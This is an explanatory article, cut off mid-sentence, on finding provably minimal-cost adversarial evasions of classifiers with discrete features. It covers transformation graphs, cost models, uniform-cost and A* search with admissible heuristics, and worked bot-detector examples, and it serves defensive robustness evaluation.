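# Finding provably minimal adversarial examples for classifiers with discrete inputs

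## What a minimal-cost evasion is and why it is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning classifier give the wrong answer. Most research concerns images, where the alteration is a faint change to the pixels. But the classifiers with the most determined opponents often work from lists of separate facts. Spam filters, fraud detectors, malware scanners and detectors of automated social-media accounts use facts such as which words a message contains, which type of phone sent a payment, or how many days old an account is. An opponent can change some of these facts, but only in whole steps, such as adding or removing a word. Each change usually takes some money or effort.

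For a classifier of this kind, one can ask which change would let a particular input evade it at the lowest cost, and sometimes prove that no lower-cost change would work. Such a proof holds only for one trained model, one starting input, one list of permitted changes and one way of assigning costs to them. The answer may be different if the model is retrained or the opponent is allowed one more kind of change.

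### Scores, thresholds and discrete features

A binary classifier puts each input x into one of two classes, such as "bot" and "human". Nearly all such classifiers compute a number, the score f(x), and compare it with a fixed threshold to choose the label F(x). In logistic regression, a simple and widely used model, the score is a weighted sum of the input's features plus a constant, w·x + b, which a further formula turns into a probability between 0 and 1. If the threshold is a probability of 0.5, the label is "bot" whenever w·x + b is above zero. Neural networks and collections of decision trees compute the score in more complicated ways but compare it with a threshold in the same way.

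An account with a bot probability of 0.51 and one with 0.99 both get the label "bot". The first is usually easier to disguise, but not always, because that depends on how hard it is for the opponent to change the relevant features.

A discrete feature takes separate values with nothing in between. Some discrete features are binary, such as whether an account has ever posted from a given app. Others are categorical, with a fixed list of values in no natural order, such as the type of device. Numerical features become discrete when the designer sorts them into buckets. With 20 buckets cut at the quantiles of the training data, each bucket holds about a twentieth of the examples, and an account with 310 tweets may get the same feature value as one with 340.

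Most models require numeric input, but numbering the devices 1, 2, 3 would impose an order that does not exist. The usual solution is one-hot encoding, which represents each category as a row of bits with exactly one 1. If the possible devices are an Android phone, an iPhone and a laptop, an iPhone becomes (0, 1, 0). Designers often encode buckets the same way.

### Evasion and the attacker's knowledge

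In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) uses "evasion" for attacks on a deployed model in which the attacker alters the inputs but not the model. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning. NIST also classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, but can often submit inputs and see the resulting scores, or only the labels. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

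Full knowledge is a strong assumption, usually made to test a system against the worst case. It is also useful for measuring minimal-cost evasion because the minimum cost depends on the model and the cost assigned to each change, not on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows less may miss the minimal-cost change and use a costlier one, but cannot succeed at a lower cost. A defender, who has the model, can therefore search with full knowledge and find a minimum that also holds for less informed attackers.

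Real attackers don't seem to search for minimal-cost evasions. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple techniques such as cropping, masking and blurring. The minimal cost is therefore a poor predictor of what attackers will do, but it is useful as a lower bound on the cost of any successful evasion.

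### Minimal adversarial cost

Let C(x, x′) be the cost of turning input x into input x′, and call x′ feasible if the permitted changes can produce it. For an input x that the classifier labels correctly, the minimal adversarial cost is

MAC(x) = min C(x, x′) over all feasible x′ with F(x′) ≠ F(x).

If no feasible input gets the other label, the cost is infinite. An attacker who wants a safety margin can require more than just crossing the threshold, for example a probability of at least 0.75 for "human". The minimum cost then rises or stays the same. The term comes from *Adversarial Learning* by Lowd and Meek (2005), who studied spam filters, as Dalvi and colleagues had in 2004.

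Test accuracy measures how a model does on inputs that nobody has adapted to evade it, so it can't substitute for minimal adversarial cost. In *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026) found that four accurate phishing detectors had a median minimal adversarial cost of only 2 units, where one unit is a change that a phisher can make within a day.

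Suppose a detector flags an account when 5a + 3b + 3c is above 5.5, where a, b and c are bits for three suspicious traits, and suppose an account has all three, for a total of 11. Removing a costs the attacker 4 units, and removing b or c costs 2 each. An attacker who starts with the trait with the largest weight removes a, which lowers the total only to 6, then removes b and evades the detector at a cost of 6. The minimal adversarial cost is therefore at most 6. But removing b and c instead lowers the total to 5 and costs only 4. Proving that 4 is the minimum requires ruling out every lower-cost option, which here means making no change, removing b alone and removing c alone. All three leave the account flagged.

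Any successful attack gives an upper bound on the minimal adversarial cost, and a proof that no attack below a certain cost succeeds gives a lower bound. When the two bounds are equal, they give the exact minimum. The proof is trivial for three features because every combination can be checked, but thirty binary features allow more than a billion combinations. Most of the difficulty of the subject lies in proving the lower bound without checking them all.

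A defender who wants to claim that evasion costs at least a given amount needs a lower bound on that cost. An attack gives only an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) draws this distinction for image classifiers and gives an example. A retraining method called defensive distillation had cut the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built three stronger attacks that succeeded on every image they tried. Stronger attacks have broken other defences often enough that NIST describes this as a pattern in the field. A lower bound avoids this problem because, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes, robustness can never fall below a proved level if the proof is correct.

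Where proofs are feasible, one can measure how far a good attack's result is from the true minimum. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used a verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image or returns one. They repeated the query over narrower and narrower ranges to close in on the true minimum, then compared it with the result of a strong gradient-based attack. On average, the attack came within about 12% of the minimum. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30% or 40% lower than the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The average therefore can't provide a guarantee for a particular input. Even though the network had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, the verifier ran out of time on more than half of the 90 cases in one of the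 two main comparisons on the ordinarily trained network, and on nearly all of them in the other.

### Why distances made for images fail on discrete inputs

These image studies measure the size of a change with a p-norm. If v is the difference between the altered and the original input, then

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The p-norm distance is ordinary straight-line distance when p = 2 and the sum of the absolute changes when p = 1. The same notation is used for two special cases: L0, the number of coordinates that differ, and L∞, the largest change to any one coordinate. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review by Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), gives the most common definition of an adversarial example as a misclassified input within a small distance ε of the original in some p-norm. This definition is reasonable for pictures because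 brightness varies almost continuously, nearly any small change to the pixels gives another picture, and nobody sees the change if it is small enough.

A one-hot category has none of these properties. Shifting (0, 1, 0) by a tenth may give (0.1, 0.9, 0), which doesn't represent any device. The model will still return a score for it, but no real payment could have those values. *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing tool for tabular data (data in rows and columns) that treats a category as invalid if any of its values is not 0 or 1, if more than one bit is on, or if none is. Rounding fixes the format but may undo the attack, since setting the largest value to 1 and the rest to 0 turns (0.1, 0.9, 0) back into (0, 1, 0), the iPhone the attack started from.

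Valid changes to a one-hot feature all have the same size. A switch from (0, 1, 0) to (1, 0, 0) alters two bits, so its length is 2 in L1, about 1.41 in L2 and 1 in L∞, whichever two categories are involved. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) identifies the resulting imbalance in mixed data, where one change of category can use up a distance budget that would cover many small numerical changes. If every feature is one-hot, an L∞ budget permits no valid change until it reaches 1, at which point it permits all of them at once.

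Distance also has little to do with what a change means or how hard it is to make. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whose employment status changes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one feature has changed, but refusing the loan would now be correct. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) conclude that it is a badly posed question whether a fraudster's switch from an Android phone to an iPhone is "imperceptible". The fraudster cares about how much the switch costs and how much money the payment brings in. Kireev and colleagues point out that the earliest work on evasion considered costs, but researchers largely dropped the idea in favour of p-norms once they began to focus on adversarial images.

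To measure evasions by cost, the defender has to estimate what the attacker spends on tools and labour, which the defender may not know. Kireev and colleagues partly solve this problem by pointing out that the estimate need not be exact as long as it is never too high. If the attacker pays more than the defender assumed, a guarantee based on the lower figure still holds.

Robustness computed in a p-norm as though the features were continuous is still useful as a lower bound on the discrete cost, provided that cost uses the same norm. The continuous input space includes every valid discrete input, so its minimum can't be higher than the discrete one. The bound may be very loose. For one bot detector, the real minimum was up to 26 times higher.

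### Evasion as a route through a graph

That comparison comes from *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes, Samarin and Troncoso, 2018). Attacks on discrete inputs already existed, but most were greedy or evolutionary searches that stopped at the first adversarial example they found and gave no evidence that its cost was low.

Kulynych and colleagues proposed treating evasion as route-finding in a graph. Each feasible input is a point, so the graph excludes impossible inputs, and each permitted single change is an arrow from one point to another, with a cost. Costs can be counts of changes or sums of money. The minimal-cost evasion is the lowest-cost route from the starting input to any point with the other label, and algorithms that provably find such routes have existed since the 1960s. Earlier attacks can also be described as ways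 of searching this kind of graph. Of the eight that Kulynych and colleagues restated in these terms, only one guaranteed a minimal cost, and it did so by exhaustive search.

The graph search was meant for two uses. One was testing security classifiers, with a detector of automated Twitter accounts as the example. The other was protecting people from classifiers used to spy on them. In website fingerprinting, someone who can observe a person's encrypted traffic tries to infer from the pattern of packets which site that person is visiting. The user can disguise the pattern by adding dummy packets, but each one uses bandwidth. Against a fingerprinting classifier with 97.8% accuracy, the graph search disguised all 577 traffic recordings, adding 12 packets on average and never more than 52. Existing defences added as many as 3,000, and all but one of them succeeded only 70% to 80% of the time.

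The comparison somewhat favors the graph search, which had to beat only one classifier and could query it freely. An observer who switched to another model might detect the disguise. The 12 packets are also only an upper bound on the minimum, because the fast search that Kulynych and colleagues used here doesn't prove that its result is minimal, although they describe the bound as tight. This hardly matters to the user, who already has a disguise that works with a known number of packets. A proof of the minimum would add only how many packets could still be saved. The owner of a bot detector does need a proof, because without one there is no assurance that easier evasions don't exist.

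## Writing down what the attacker can change and what it costs

In Kulynych and colleagues' *transformation graph*, each node is a feasible input, and each edge from x to x′ is a permitted change with a positive cost ω(x, x′). The graph doesn't depend on the classifier, so a defender can define it once and use it to compare several models.

### Inputs and single changes

An input belongs in the graph if a real account, payment or web page could produce it. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), a system for attacking neural networks that read tabular data, distinguishes structure constraints from relation constraints. Structure constraints follow from how the designer built the features. For example, a yes/no feature can't be 0.5. Relation constraints limit which feature values can occur together. A web page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external links, although each value is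 possible by itself. The code that computes the features usually reveals the structure constraints. Finding relation constraints takes expert knowledge or a program that searches the data for combinations that never or almost never occur.

The edges depend on what counts as one change. In the 2018 bot study, Kulynych and colleagues let an edge move a feature up or down by one bucket. Kireev and colleagues later let an edge change a feature to any other value. If every edge costs 1, going from bucket 3 to bucket 7 costs 4 under the one-bucket rule and 1 under the any-value rule. One-bucket moves make sense for something the attacker has to build up, such as a number of tweets, while the any-value rule makes sense for something the attacker can swap in one step, such as a device type.

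*Treant* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019), a method for training decision trees that resist evasion, describes the changes with rules instead of a graph. Each rule names a feature, the range its current value must lie in, the amounts the attacker may add, and a cost. The attacker can apply rules in any order, any number of times, until a fixed budget runs out. One rule can stand for many edges. But a rule's condition depends only on the feature being changed, so it can't express a requirement such as "only an account with a photo can buy followers", which a graph can express by leaving out those edges for accounts without a photo.

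No edge changes an immutable feature, and edges change a one-way feature in only one direction. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) shows how much this matters in lending, where a person refused a loan may be unable to do anything to get a different answer. In its made-up example, the model uses two yes/no features, "has applied before" and "is 60 or older", which can only go from no to yes. Someone with two noes can therefore reach all four combinations, but someone with two yeses can't change either feature. The most accurate classifier for the example refuses exactly the people with two yeses, so 42 of the 150 applicants can do nothing to get approved. Their minimal adversarial cost is infinite, which is bad for loan applicants but is what a security team would ideally want for bots trying to evade a detector.

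### Putting a price on each change

The cost of a path is the sum of its edge costs:

W(x₁ → x₂ → … → xₙ) = ω(x₁, x₂) + ω(x₂, x₃) + … + ω(xₙ₋₁, xₙ).

The cost C(x, x′) of turning one input into another is the cost of the lowest-cost path between them. A path's cost is the sum of its edge costs, which assumes that one change doesn't affect the cost of the next. This assumption fails when one purchase changes several features. Someone who buys an old account gets its age, followers and tweets together, so the graph needs a separate edge that changes all three at a single cost.

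The simplest choice is to give every edge a cost of 1, which makes the path cost the number of changes and treats all changes as equally hard. If each edge's cost is its L1 length instead, the cost depends on the encoding. Changing a one-hot category has an L1 length of 2, while changing a yes/no feature stored as a single bit has a length of 1, so the category change would cost twice as much only because of how it is stored. Kulynych and colleagues avoided this by giving each yes/no feature two bits, one for yes and one for no. Every edge then cost 2, and the number of changes was half the path cost. Halving the L1 distance between the first and last vectors doesn't always give the number of changes. Four one-bucket moves of the same feature can have a path cost of 8 while the first and last vectors differ in only two bits, a distance of 2.

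Lowd and Meek's cost function gives each feature a weight aᵢ and sums aᵢ|xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over the features, so raising a feature costs as much as lowering it by the same amount. In practice, one direction is often harder than the other. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* that it is easier to remove a digital signature from a malicious program than to add one from Microsoft. They also count lost functionality and a higher risk of detection as costs. A web page that secretly mines cryptocurrency can't earn money without its mining function, and a spammer who posts more than 99% of users do is more likely to be noticed.

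Chen and colleagues suggest rating the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, and setting tighter limits on changes with higher costs. These ratings are much easier to get right than exact costs. But because each limit applies separately, an attacker who moves every feature to its limit is treated the same as one who moves a single feature. To measure the total cost of an attack, Chen and colleagues therefore go back to a weighted sum, with different weights for raising and lowering a feature.

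Money is the most concrete unit. For fraudulent card payments, Kireev and colleagues assumed $0.10 to change the device type, $0.20 for a new email domain, and $20 for a different type of card, which was roughly the darknet price. Dollar costs need not be proportional to the size of the change. Some borrowers raise their credit score by paying to share the credit of a stranger with a good record. Kireev and colleagues assumed that each such deal closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1 and, for the sake of example, costs $10,000. Going from s to s′ then costs

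$10,000 × log₂((1 − s)/(1 − s′)),

so it costs the same to go from 0.5 to 0.75 as from 0.9 to 0.95. In a graph, each deal is just one edge.

Costs measured in time are harder to add. Allagan and colleagues based their costs for phishing sites on how long each change takes to have an effect. But two changes that each take a day can happen on the same day, so a total of 2 days can be too high, and overestimating the cost undermines the guarantee. Adding the costs makes more sense if the units stand for effort, which is closer to how Allagan and colleagues describe them.

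### When the attacker has succeeded

The last thing to write down is the goal test, which determines whether the attacker can stop at a given node. The test can require just a flipped label or a specified level of confidence. In logistic regression, the probability of "bot" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so an account counts as at least 75% likely to be human when its score is at or below −ln 3, about −1.10.

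Both tests assume that the original label is still correct after the input changes. That assumption is safe for bots, since a bot that has bought some likes is still a bot, but less safe for loan applicants, since the right decision can change with their circumstances.

### An account with four signals

Suppose a linear detector looks at four yes/no signals, A, B, C and D, and classifies an account as human if its score is 0 or below. An account with all four signals scores 3.2. Removing A lowers the score by 2.0, B by 1.5, C by 1.0 and D by 0.8. There are 16 states, one for each set of signals the attacker might remove. The table gives the cost of reaching each state, first with every change costing 1 and then with costs of 4, 2, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D.

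| Signals removed | Score | Cost at 1 each | Cost at 4, 2, 1, 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3.2 | 0 | 0 | flagged |
| A | 1.2 | 1 | 4 | flagged |
| B | 1.7 | 1 | 2 | flagged |
| C | 2.2 | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| D | 2.4 | 1 | 1 | flagged |
| A, B | −0.3 | 2 | 6 | passes |
| A, C | 0.2 | 2 | 5 | flagged |
| A, D | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | flagged |
| B, C | 0.7 | 2 | 3 | flagged |
| B, D | 0.9 | 2 | 3 | flagged |
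| C, D | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | flagged |
| A, B, C | −1.3 | 3 | 7 | passes |
| A, B, D | −1.1 | 3 | 7 | passes |
| A, C, D | −0.6 | 3 | 6 | passes |
| B, C, D | −0.1 | 3 | 4 | passes |
| A, B, C, D | −2.1 | 4 | 8 | passes |

When every change costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is 2. No single change evades the detector, and the only pair that does is removing A and B. With unequal costs, removing A and B costs 6, but removing B, C and D costs 4. The detector flags all seven states that cost less than 4, so 4 is the minimum.

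The defender doesn't need to know every cost exactly. A could cost anything from 2 upwards and the minimum would still be 4, because the attacker doesn't need A. But if B cost 3 instead of 2, the minimum would be 5.

If the score comes from logistic regression and the attacker wants to look at least 75% human, only three states qualify: the one with changes A, B and C; the one with A, B and D (just barely); and the one with all four. The minimum cost rises from 2 to 3 when every change costs 1, and from 4 to 7 with the unequal costs.

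### Counting the states

This example has 16 states but 65 paths to them, if the order of the changes matters and the attacker never undoes one. The number of states is easy to confuse with the number of paths, and Kulynych and colleagues did so in the toy example of their 2018 paper. Their example has two features, the age of an account in days and its number of replies. Each edge moves one of them up or down by 1, so a typical node has four possible moves. Allowing at most 30 steps up or down, they put the number of nodes at up to 4³⁰, or 2⁶⁰, and calculated that a search taking a nanosecond per node could need 36 years.

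But 4³⁰ is the number of sequences of 30 moves, and a huge number of them end at the same node. Two features that can each move 30 steps either way have only 61 × 61 = 3,721 combinations of values, or 1,861 if the limit is 30 moves in total. A search that records the nodes it has visited, as theirs does, would get through all 3,721 in about 4 microseconds at that speed.

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten features with 61 values each give 61¹⁰ states, about 7 × 10¹⁷, and a search that checks one state per nanosecond would take 23 years. A yes/no feature only doubles the number of states, but 60 of them give 2⁶⁰ states, which would take 36 years to search.

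If some features can change independently of the others, Kothari and colleagues list the reachable values for each independent group separately and then combine the lists. This generates the states much faster but doesn't reduce their number, so a check that treats the model as a black box may still have to try every combination.

### Mistakes in the graph

Suppose the defender in the four-signal example doesn't realise that an attacker can remove D. With the unequal prices, the cheapest evasion left in the graph is A and B, so the computed minimum is 6 instead of 4. Leaving out an action can never make a classifier look weaker, because every path in the smaller graph also exists in the larger one. Allagan and colleagues use this argument about their own model, in which phishers can remove suspicious traits but can't add innocent-looking ones, so the true costs may be lower than those reported.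 A coarse grid for a numerical feature can also overstate the minimum, since a cheaper evasion may lie between two grid points.

A missing action is hard to notice because the proof is still correct, but for an incomplete graph. The mistake becomes apparent when a real attacker gets past the detector at a lower cost than the supposed minimum. To check sooner, a defender can add actions the attacker might have to the graph one at a time and see whether the minimum falls.

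A search that isn't exhaustive can produce the same symptom. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a tool that suggests how people could change a model's decision, on a set of home-equity credit applications. DiCE found no such change for 42.7% of the applicants whom one tree-based model had refused, but about half of the applicants it failed to help did have a way to get approved.

Including impossible actions has the opposite effect. If A can't be removed but the graph has an edge for removing it, the computed minimum with equal costs is 2, when the true minimum is 3. The defender's guarantee still holds, since evasion does cost at least 2, but the classifier looks weaker than it is, and the defender may spend money on a threat that doesn't exist. This mistake is visible in the output because the minimum-cost path contains a step that nobody could carry out.

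Such a step can be hard to spot by eye when many features change at once. On the same credit data, Kothari and colleagues proved that 22.2% of the people refused by a logistic regression model could not change the decision. A method that enforced only whole-number values and one-way changes seemed to find a way for about 99%. Much of what it suggested was impossible because it broke constraints that tie several features together. Catching these violations reliably requires a program that checks every constraint.

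Some researchers don't restrict the attacker at all. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of network-intrusion data, treats every feature it uses as under the attacker's control, and lists this among its limitations. Silva and colleagues keep invalid examples in their robustness score but can give them less weight. Reducing their weight is reasonable for an average, but it wouldn't work for a minimum because a single impossible input can determine the result.

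Treating linked features separately can make the detector look stronger or weaker than it is. Suppose C means "has never replied to anyone", D means "has never posted", and the site counts a reply as a post. Removing C alone would give an account that has replied but never posted, so four of the 16 states can't exist. A single reply also removes both signals. If it costs 1, the attacker can remove B, C and D for 3, not 4, so the original graph made the detector look too strong. If a reply instead triggered another signal that raised the score, treating the features separately could make the detector look too weak.

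These errors produce inputs with inconsistent features. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a total debt that has to equal mortgage debt plus credit-card debt. The remedy is to let one edge change all the linked features together, even those the attacker can't change directly. In one of Kothari and colleagues' examples, an applicant whose account history grows by two years also gets two years older. Kireev and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing features that don't depend on each other.

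Data can reveal some of these mistakes. Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of constraints by its completeness, meaning how many real inputs it accepts, and its soundness, meaning how many impossible inputs it rejects. The classifier can look too strong if the constraints reject real inputs, because this removes nodes from the graph, and too weak if they accept impossible ones. Completeness is easier to check because any set of genuine records will do, whereas checking soundness requires someone to come up with inputs that are known to be impossible.

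## Searching for the cheapest evasion with a guarantee

The four-signal example was small enough to solve by listing all 16 states. Larger graphs need a search algorithm, which generates states as it goes and stops when it can prove that no other evasion costs less than the one it has found.

### Uniform-cost search

Uniform-cost search examines inputs in order of path cost. It keeps a queue of inputs it has reached but not examined, each with the cost g of the path to it, and a visited set of inputs it has examined.

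1. Put the starting input in the queue with g = 0.
2. Remove the input with the lowest g. If it is already in the visited set, discard it and repeat this step.
3. If the input passes the goal test, stop and return g.
4. Otherwise add it to the visited set. For each edge leaving it, put the neighbour in the queue with a cost of g plus the edge cost.
5. Go back to step 2. If the queue is empty, no evasion exists in the graph.

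Researchers call step 4 "expanding" an input, and they often measure a search's work by the number of expansions. The visited set saves a lot of this work, because without it the search could expand the same account several times, once for each order in which the attacker might make the changes.

Every edge has a positive cost, so extending a path always raises its cost. Inputs leave the queue in order of cost. When the first evading input leaves the queue at cost g, every input still in the queue costs at least g, and so does any input reached through one of them. This proves, without generating the rest of the graph, that no evading input costs less than g.

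The proof depends on testing for the goal when an input leaves the queue (step 3), not when it enters (step 4). Take the four-signal account with costs of 4, 2, 1 and 1, and write {A, B} for the account with signals A and B removed. The search expands the start, then {C} and {D} at cost 1. At cost 2 it may take {B} next, which adds {A, B} to the queue at cost 6. {A, B} evades the detector, so a search that tested inputs as they entered would stop there and report 6. But {C, D} is still in the queue at cost 2, and removing B as well gives {B, C, D}, which evades the detector at cost 4. Testing inputs as they leave finds {B, C, D} first, because it leaves the queue before {A, B}.

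Allagan and colleagues use this algorithm with a budget of 18 units. Their program doesn't queue any input that would cost more than that to reach, and it returns infinity if the queue runs out. An infinite result therefore proves that evasion costs more than 18 units, but not that it is impossible.

### A* and the estimate of the remaining cost

Uniform-cost search does not use any estimate of how close an account is to passing. With unit costs, it must expand the four-signal account and all four single removals before any pair. Six pairs then tie at cost 2, and if {A, B} comes last, the search expands the other five first.

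A* search adds an estimate of the cost still to come. Hart, Nilsson and Raphael (1968), in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths*, introduced it with the example of finding the shortest road route between two cities. No road is shorter than the straight line, so the straight-line distance to the destination gives a safe estimate of the remaining distance. A* runs the same steps as uniform-cost search but removes the input with the lowest value of

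g(x) + h(x),

where g(x) is the cost of the best path found to x so far and h(x), the heuristic, is the estimated cost from x to the nearest goal. (Textbooks call this sum f, but here f is the classifier's score.) If h is zero everywhere, A* is just uniform-cost search.

The scoring table in the 2018 paper by Kulynych and colleagues gives a different formula. For a neighbour v′ reached from v, it lists ω(v, v′) as the score for uniform-cost search and ω(v, v′) + h(v′) for A*. Both leave out g(v), the cost of getting to v in the first place. The standard scores are

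- uniform-cost search: g(v) + ω(v, v′)
- A*: g(v) + ω(v, v′) + h(v′).

A program that followed the table literally would order the queue by the cost of the last step. With unit costs, every account would tie at 1, and uniform-cost search could return {B, C, D} at cost 3 when the minimum is 2. The mistake is probably confined to the table, because the *Guide* to trickster, the same team's software, has a toy example in which the search returns a path of ten changes at the correct minimum cost.

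A heuristic is *admissible* if h(x) never exceeds the true cost of getting from x to the nearest goal. Hart and colleagues proved that A* with an admissible heuristic returns a minimal-cost path. Suppose the search is about to return an evasion that costs more than the minimal adversarial cost, MAC. The queue must then contain an input n that lies on a minimal-cost path and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. Since h is admissible, g(n) + h(n) is at most MAC. The costlier evasion has h = 0, so its sum is its full cost, which is above MAC, and A* would have removed n first.

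A heuristic is *consistent* if, for every edge from a to b,

h(a) ≤ ω(a, b) + h(b).

A heuristic is consistent if no single step lowers the estimate by more than the step's cost. A consistent heuristic that is zero at every goal is also admissible, which follows from adding up this inequality along a path. An admissible heuristic may not be consistent, though, and A* can then miss the minimum if it ignores new paths to accounts in its visited set. Suppose an attacker can reach account b directly at a cost of 3, or through account a at a cost of 1 + 1, and that getting from b to an evasion costs another 3. The minimum is 5. Let the estimates be 4 at a, which is exact, and 0 at b, which is low but admissible. A* expands b first, because 3 + 0 is less than 1 + 4, and adds the evasion to the queue at a cost of 6. It then expands a and finds the path to b that costs 2. If it discards this path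 because b is already in the visited set, it returns the evasion with a cost of 6.

The remedy is to move b from the visited set back to the queue whenever the search finds a cheaper path to it. This is never necessary with a consistent heuristic, because A* has always found the cheapest path to an input by the time it expands it. Hart and colleagues also proved that, if the heuristic is consistent, any other algorithm that guarantees a minimum from the same information must expand every input that A* expands, apart from ties. This result doesn't cover running time, and they pointed out that an estimate that is slow to compute may take more time than it saves.

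### Distance to the boundary as a heuristic

For evasion, the counterpart of the straight-line distance is the distance to the decision boundary when features may also take fractional values. Kulynych and colleagues proved that this distance is admissible if each edge cost is the distance between the edge's endpoints in some norm, ω(a, b) = ‖a − b‖.

Let S be any set of vectors that contains all the nodes of the graph, for example all real vectors of the right length. Define r(x) as the distance from x to the nearest point of S that passes the goal test. Now take any path in the graph from x through v₁, v₂, …, vₖ to an evading input x′. Then

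r(x) ≤ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − v₁‖ + ‖v₁ − v₂‖ + … + ‖vₖ − x′‖.

The first inequality holds because x′ belongs to S and passes the test, so the nearest such point can't be farther away than x′. The second is the triangle inequality, and its right-hand side is the path cost. This holds for every path to every evading input, so r(x) can't exceed the lowest cost among those paths. The argument still works if some edges cost more than the distance they cover, so a defender can raise individual edge costs without losing the guarantee.

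The exact distance is also consistent. For an edge from a to b, let z be the passing point nearest to b. Then

r(a) ≤ ‖a − z‖ ≤ ‖a − b‖ + ‖b − z‖ = ω(a, b) + r(b).

Any lower bound on r(x) is also admissible, which is useful when the exact distance is hard to compute, but it may not be consistent. Suppose a verifier proves that the boundary is at least 3 away from a, but runs out of time at b after proving only 0.5. If the edge from a to b has weight 1, consistency would require 3 ≤ 1 + 0.5, which is false. Both bounds are correct, but the one at a is much tighter. Hart and colleagues warned that inconsistency tends to arise when the computation is more elaborate at some nodes than at others. The search can raise the bound at b to 3 − 1 = 2, since a path from b to the boundary with total weight below 2 would contradict the bound at a, but it should still be able to put visited inputs back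 in the queue.

### The formula for linear scores

For a linear score f(x) = w·x + b, the distance to the boundary has a simple formula. It uses the *dual norm* of the weights, which is the largest change in score that a step of length 1 can produce:

D = max w·v over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

A step Δ can therefore change the score by at most D‖Δ‖. To bring a score of f(x) to zero, the step must have a length of at least |f(x)|/D, and a step in the most effective direction needs no more than that. So, for an account that the detector still flags,

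h(x) = |f(x)| / D,

and h(x) = 0 for an account that passes.

If the edge costs are L1 distances, D is the largest absolute weight, because a change of total size 1 has the most effect when it is all made to the feature with that weight. For L∞ distances, D is the sum of the absolute weights, because a step of size 1 can change every feature by 1 at once. In general, for p-norm distances, D is the dual norm of the weights, which is the q-norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The L2 norm is its own dual.

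In the four-signal example with unit costs, each signal is a single bit, so every removal has an L1 length of 1. The largest weight is 2.0 and the starting score is 3.2, so h starts at 3.2 / 2.0 = 1.6. The next table lists every account that A* generates.

| Signals removed | g | h | g + h | What A* does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 | expands it first |
| A | 1 | 0.60 | 1.60 | expands it second |
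| B | 1 | 0.85 | 1.85 | expands it third |
| A, B | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | returns it |
| C | 1 | 1.10 | 2.10 | leaves it in the queue |
| A, C | 2 | 0.10 | 2.10 | leaves it in the queue |
| D | 1 | 1.20 | 2.20 | leaves it in the queue |
| A, D | 2 | 0.20 | 2.20 | leaves it in the queue |
| B, C | 2 | 0.35 | 2.35 | leaves it in the queue |
| B, D | 2 | 0.45 | 2.45 | leaves it in the queue |

A* puts {A, B} in the queue when it expands {A}, but it can't return it yet, because the estimates still allow for an evasion through {B} at cost 1.85. After expanding {B}, it returns {A, B} at cost 2. This takes three expansions, while uniform-cost search needs at least five. A* doesn't need to expand {C} or {D}, because their sums rule out any evasion through them that costs less than 2.1.

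An attacker who wants a safety margin has to bring the score down to some target t below zero, and the estimate becomes

h(x) = (f(x) − t) / D

as long as f(x) is above t, and zero after that. For a 75% probability of "human", t is about −1.10, so the starting estimate rises from 1.6 to 4.30/2.0 = 2.15. Since the attacker can't make a fraction of a change, this already proves that at least three are necessary, and three is the true minimum. It isn't safe to keep using |f(x)| with a stricter target. Once the account has crossed the ordinary threshold, |f(x)| grows as the score approaches t, so the estimate would go up while the remaining cost goes down.

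### When the estimate is too small to help

Removing one signal changes one bit, which is a change of length 1 in L1, L2 and L∞. All three norms therefore give admissible heuristics for the same unit costs, but L1 gives the tightest lower bound. At the start, the estimates are 1.6 for L1, 1.14 for L2 and 0.60 for L∞. With L2 or L∞, all four single removals have a g + h below 2, so A* expands them all, as uniform-cost search would.

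A* always expands every input that it can reach through inputs whose g + h is below the minimal adversarial cost. If all edges cost the same and h is always less than the cost of one edge, this includes every reachable input whose cost is at least one edge below the minimum. The heuristic can then save work only among inputs whose cost equals the minimum. Kulynych and colleagues found roughly this pattern with their bot detector. Their L2 estimate averaged 0.52, compared with an edge cost of 1.41, and their L∞ estimate averaged 0.059, compared with an edge cost of 1. Both searches took about as long as uniform-cost search. Only the L1 estimate exceeded the edge cost on average, at 2.18 compared with 2, and it did consistently better.

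### Unequal costs and the score drop per unit of cost

Norm distances can't describe every set of costs. For instance, they assign the same cost to raising a feature as to lowering it by the same amount. When Kulynych and colleagues assigned dollar costs to their edges, they went back to uniform-cost search. They suggested that a weighted norm might yield an admissible heuristic, but left the derivation for later work.

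One can get such a heuristic without any norm by looking at how much score an attacker can remove per unit of cost. Let ρ be the largest value of

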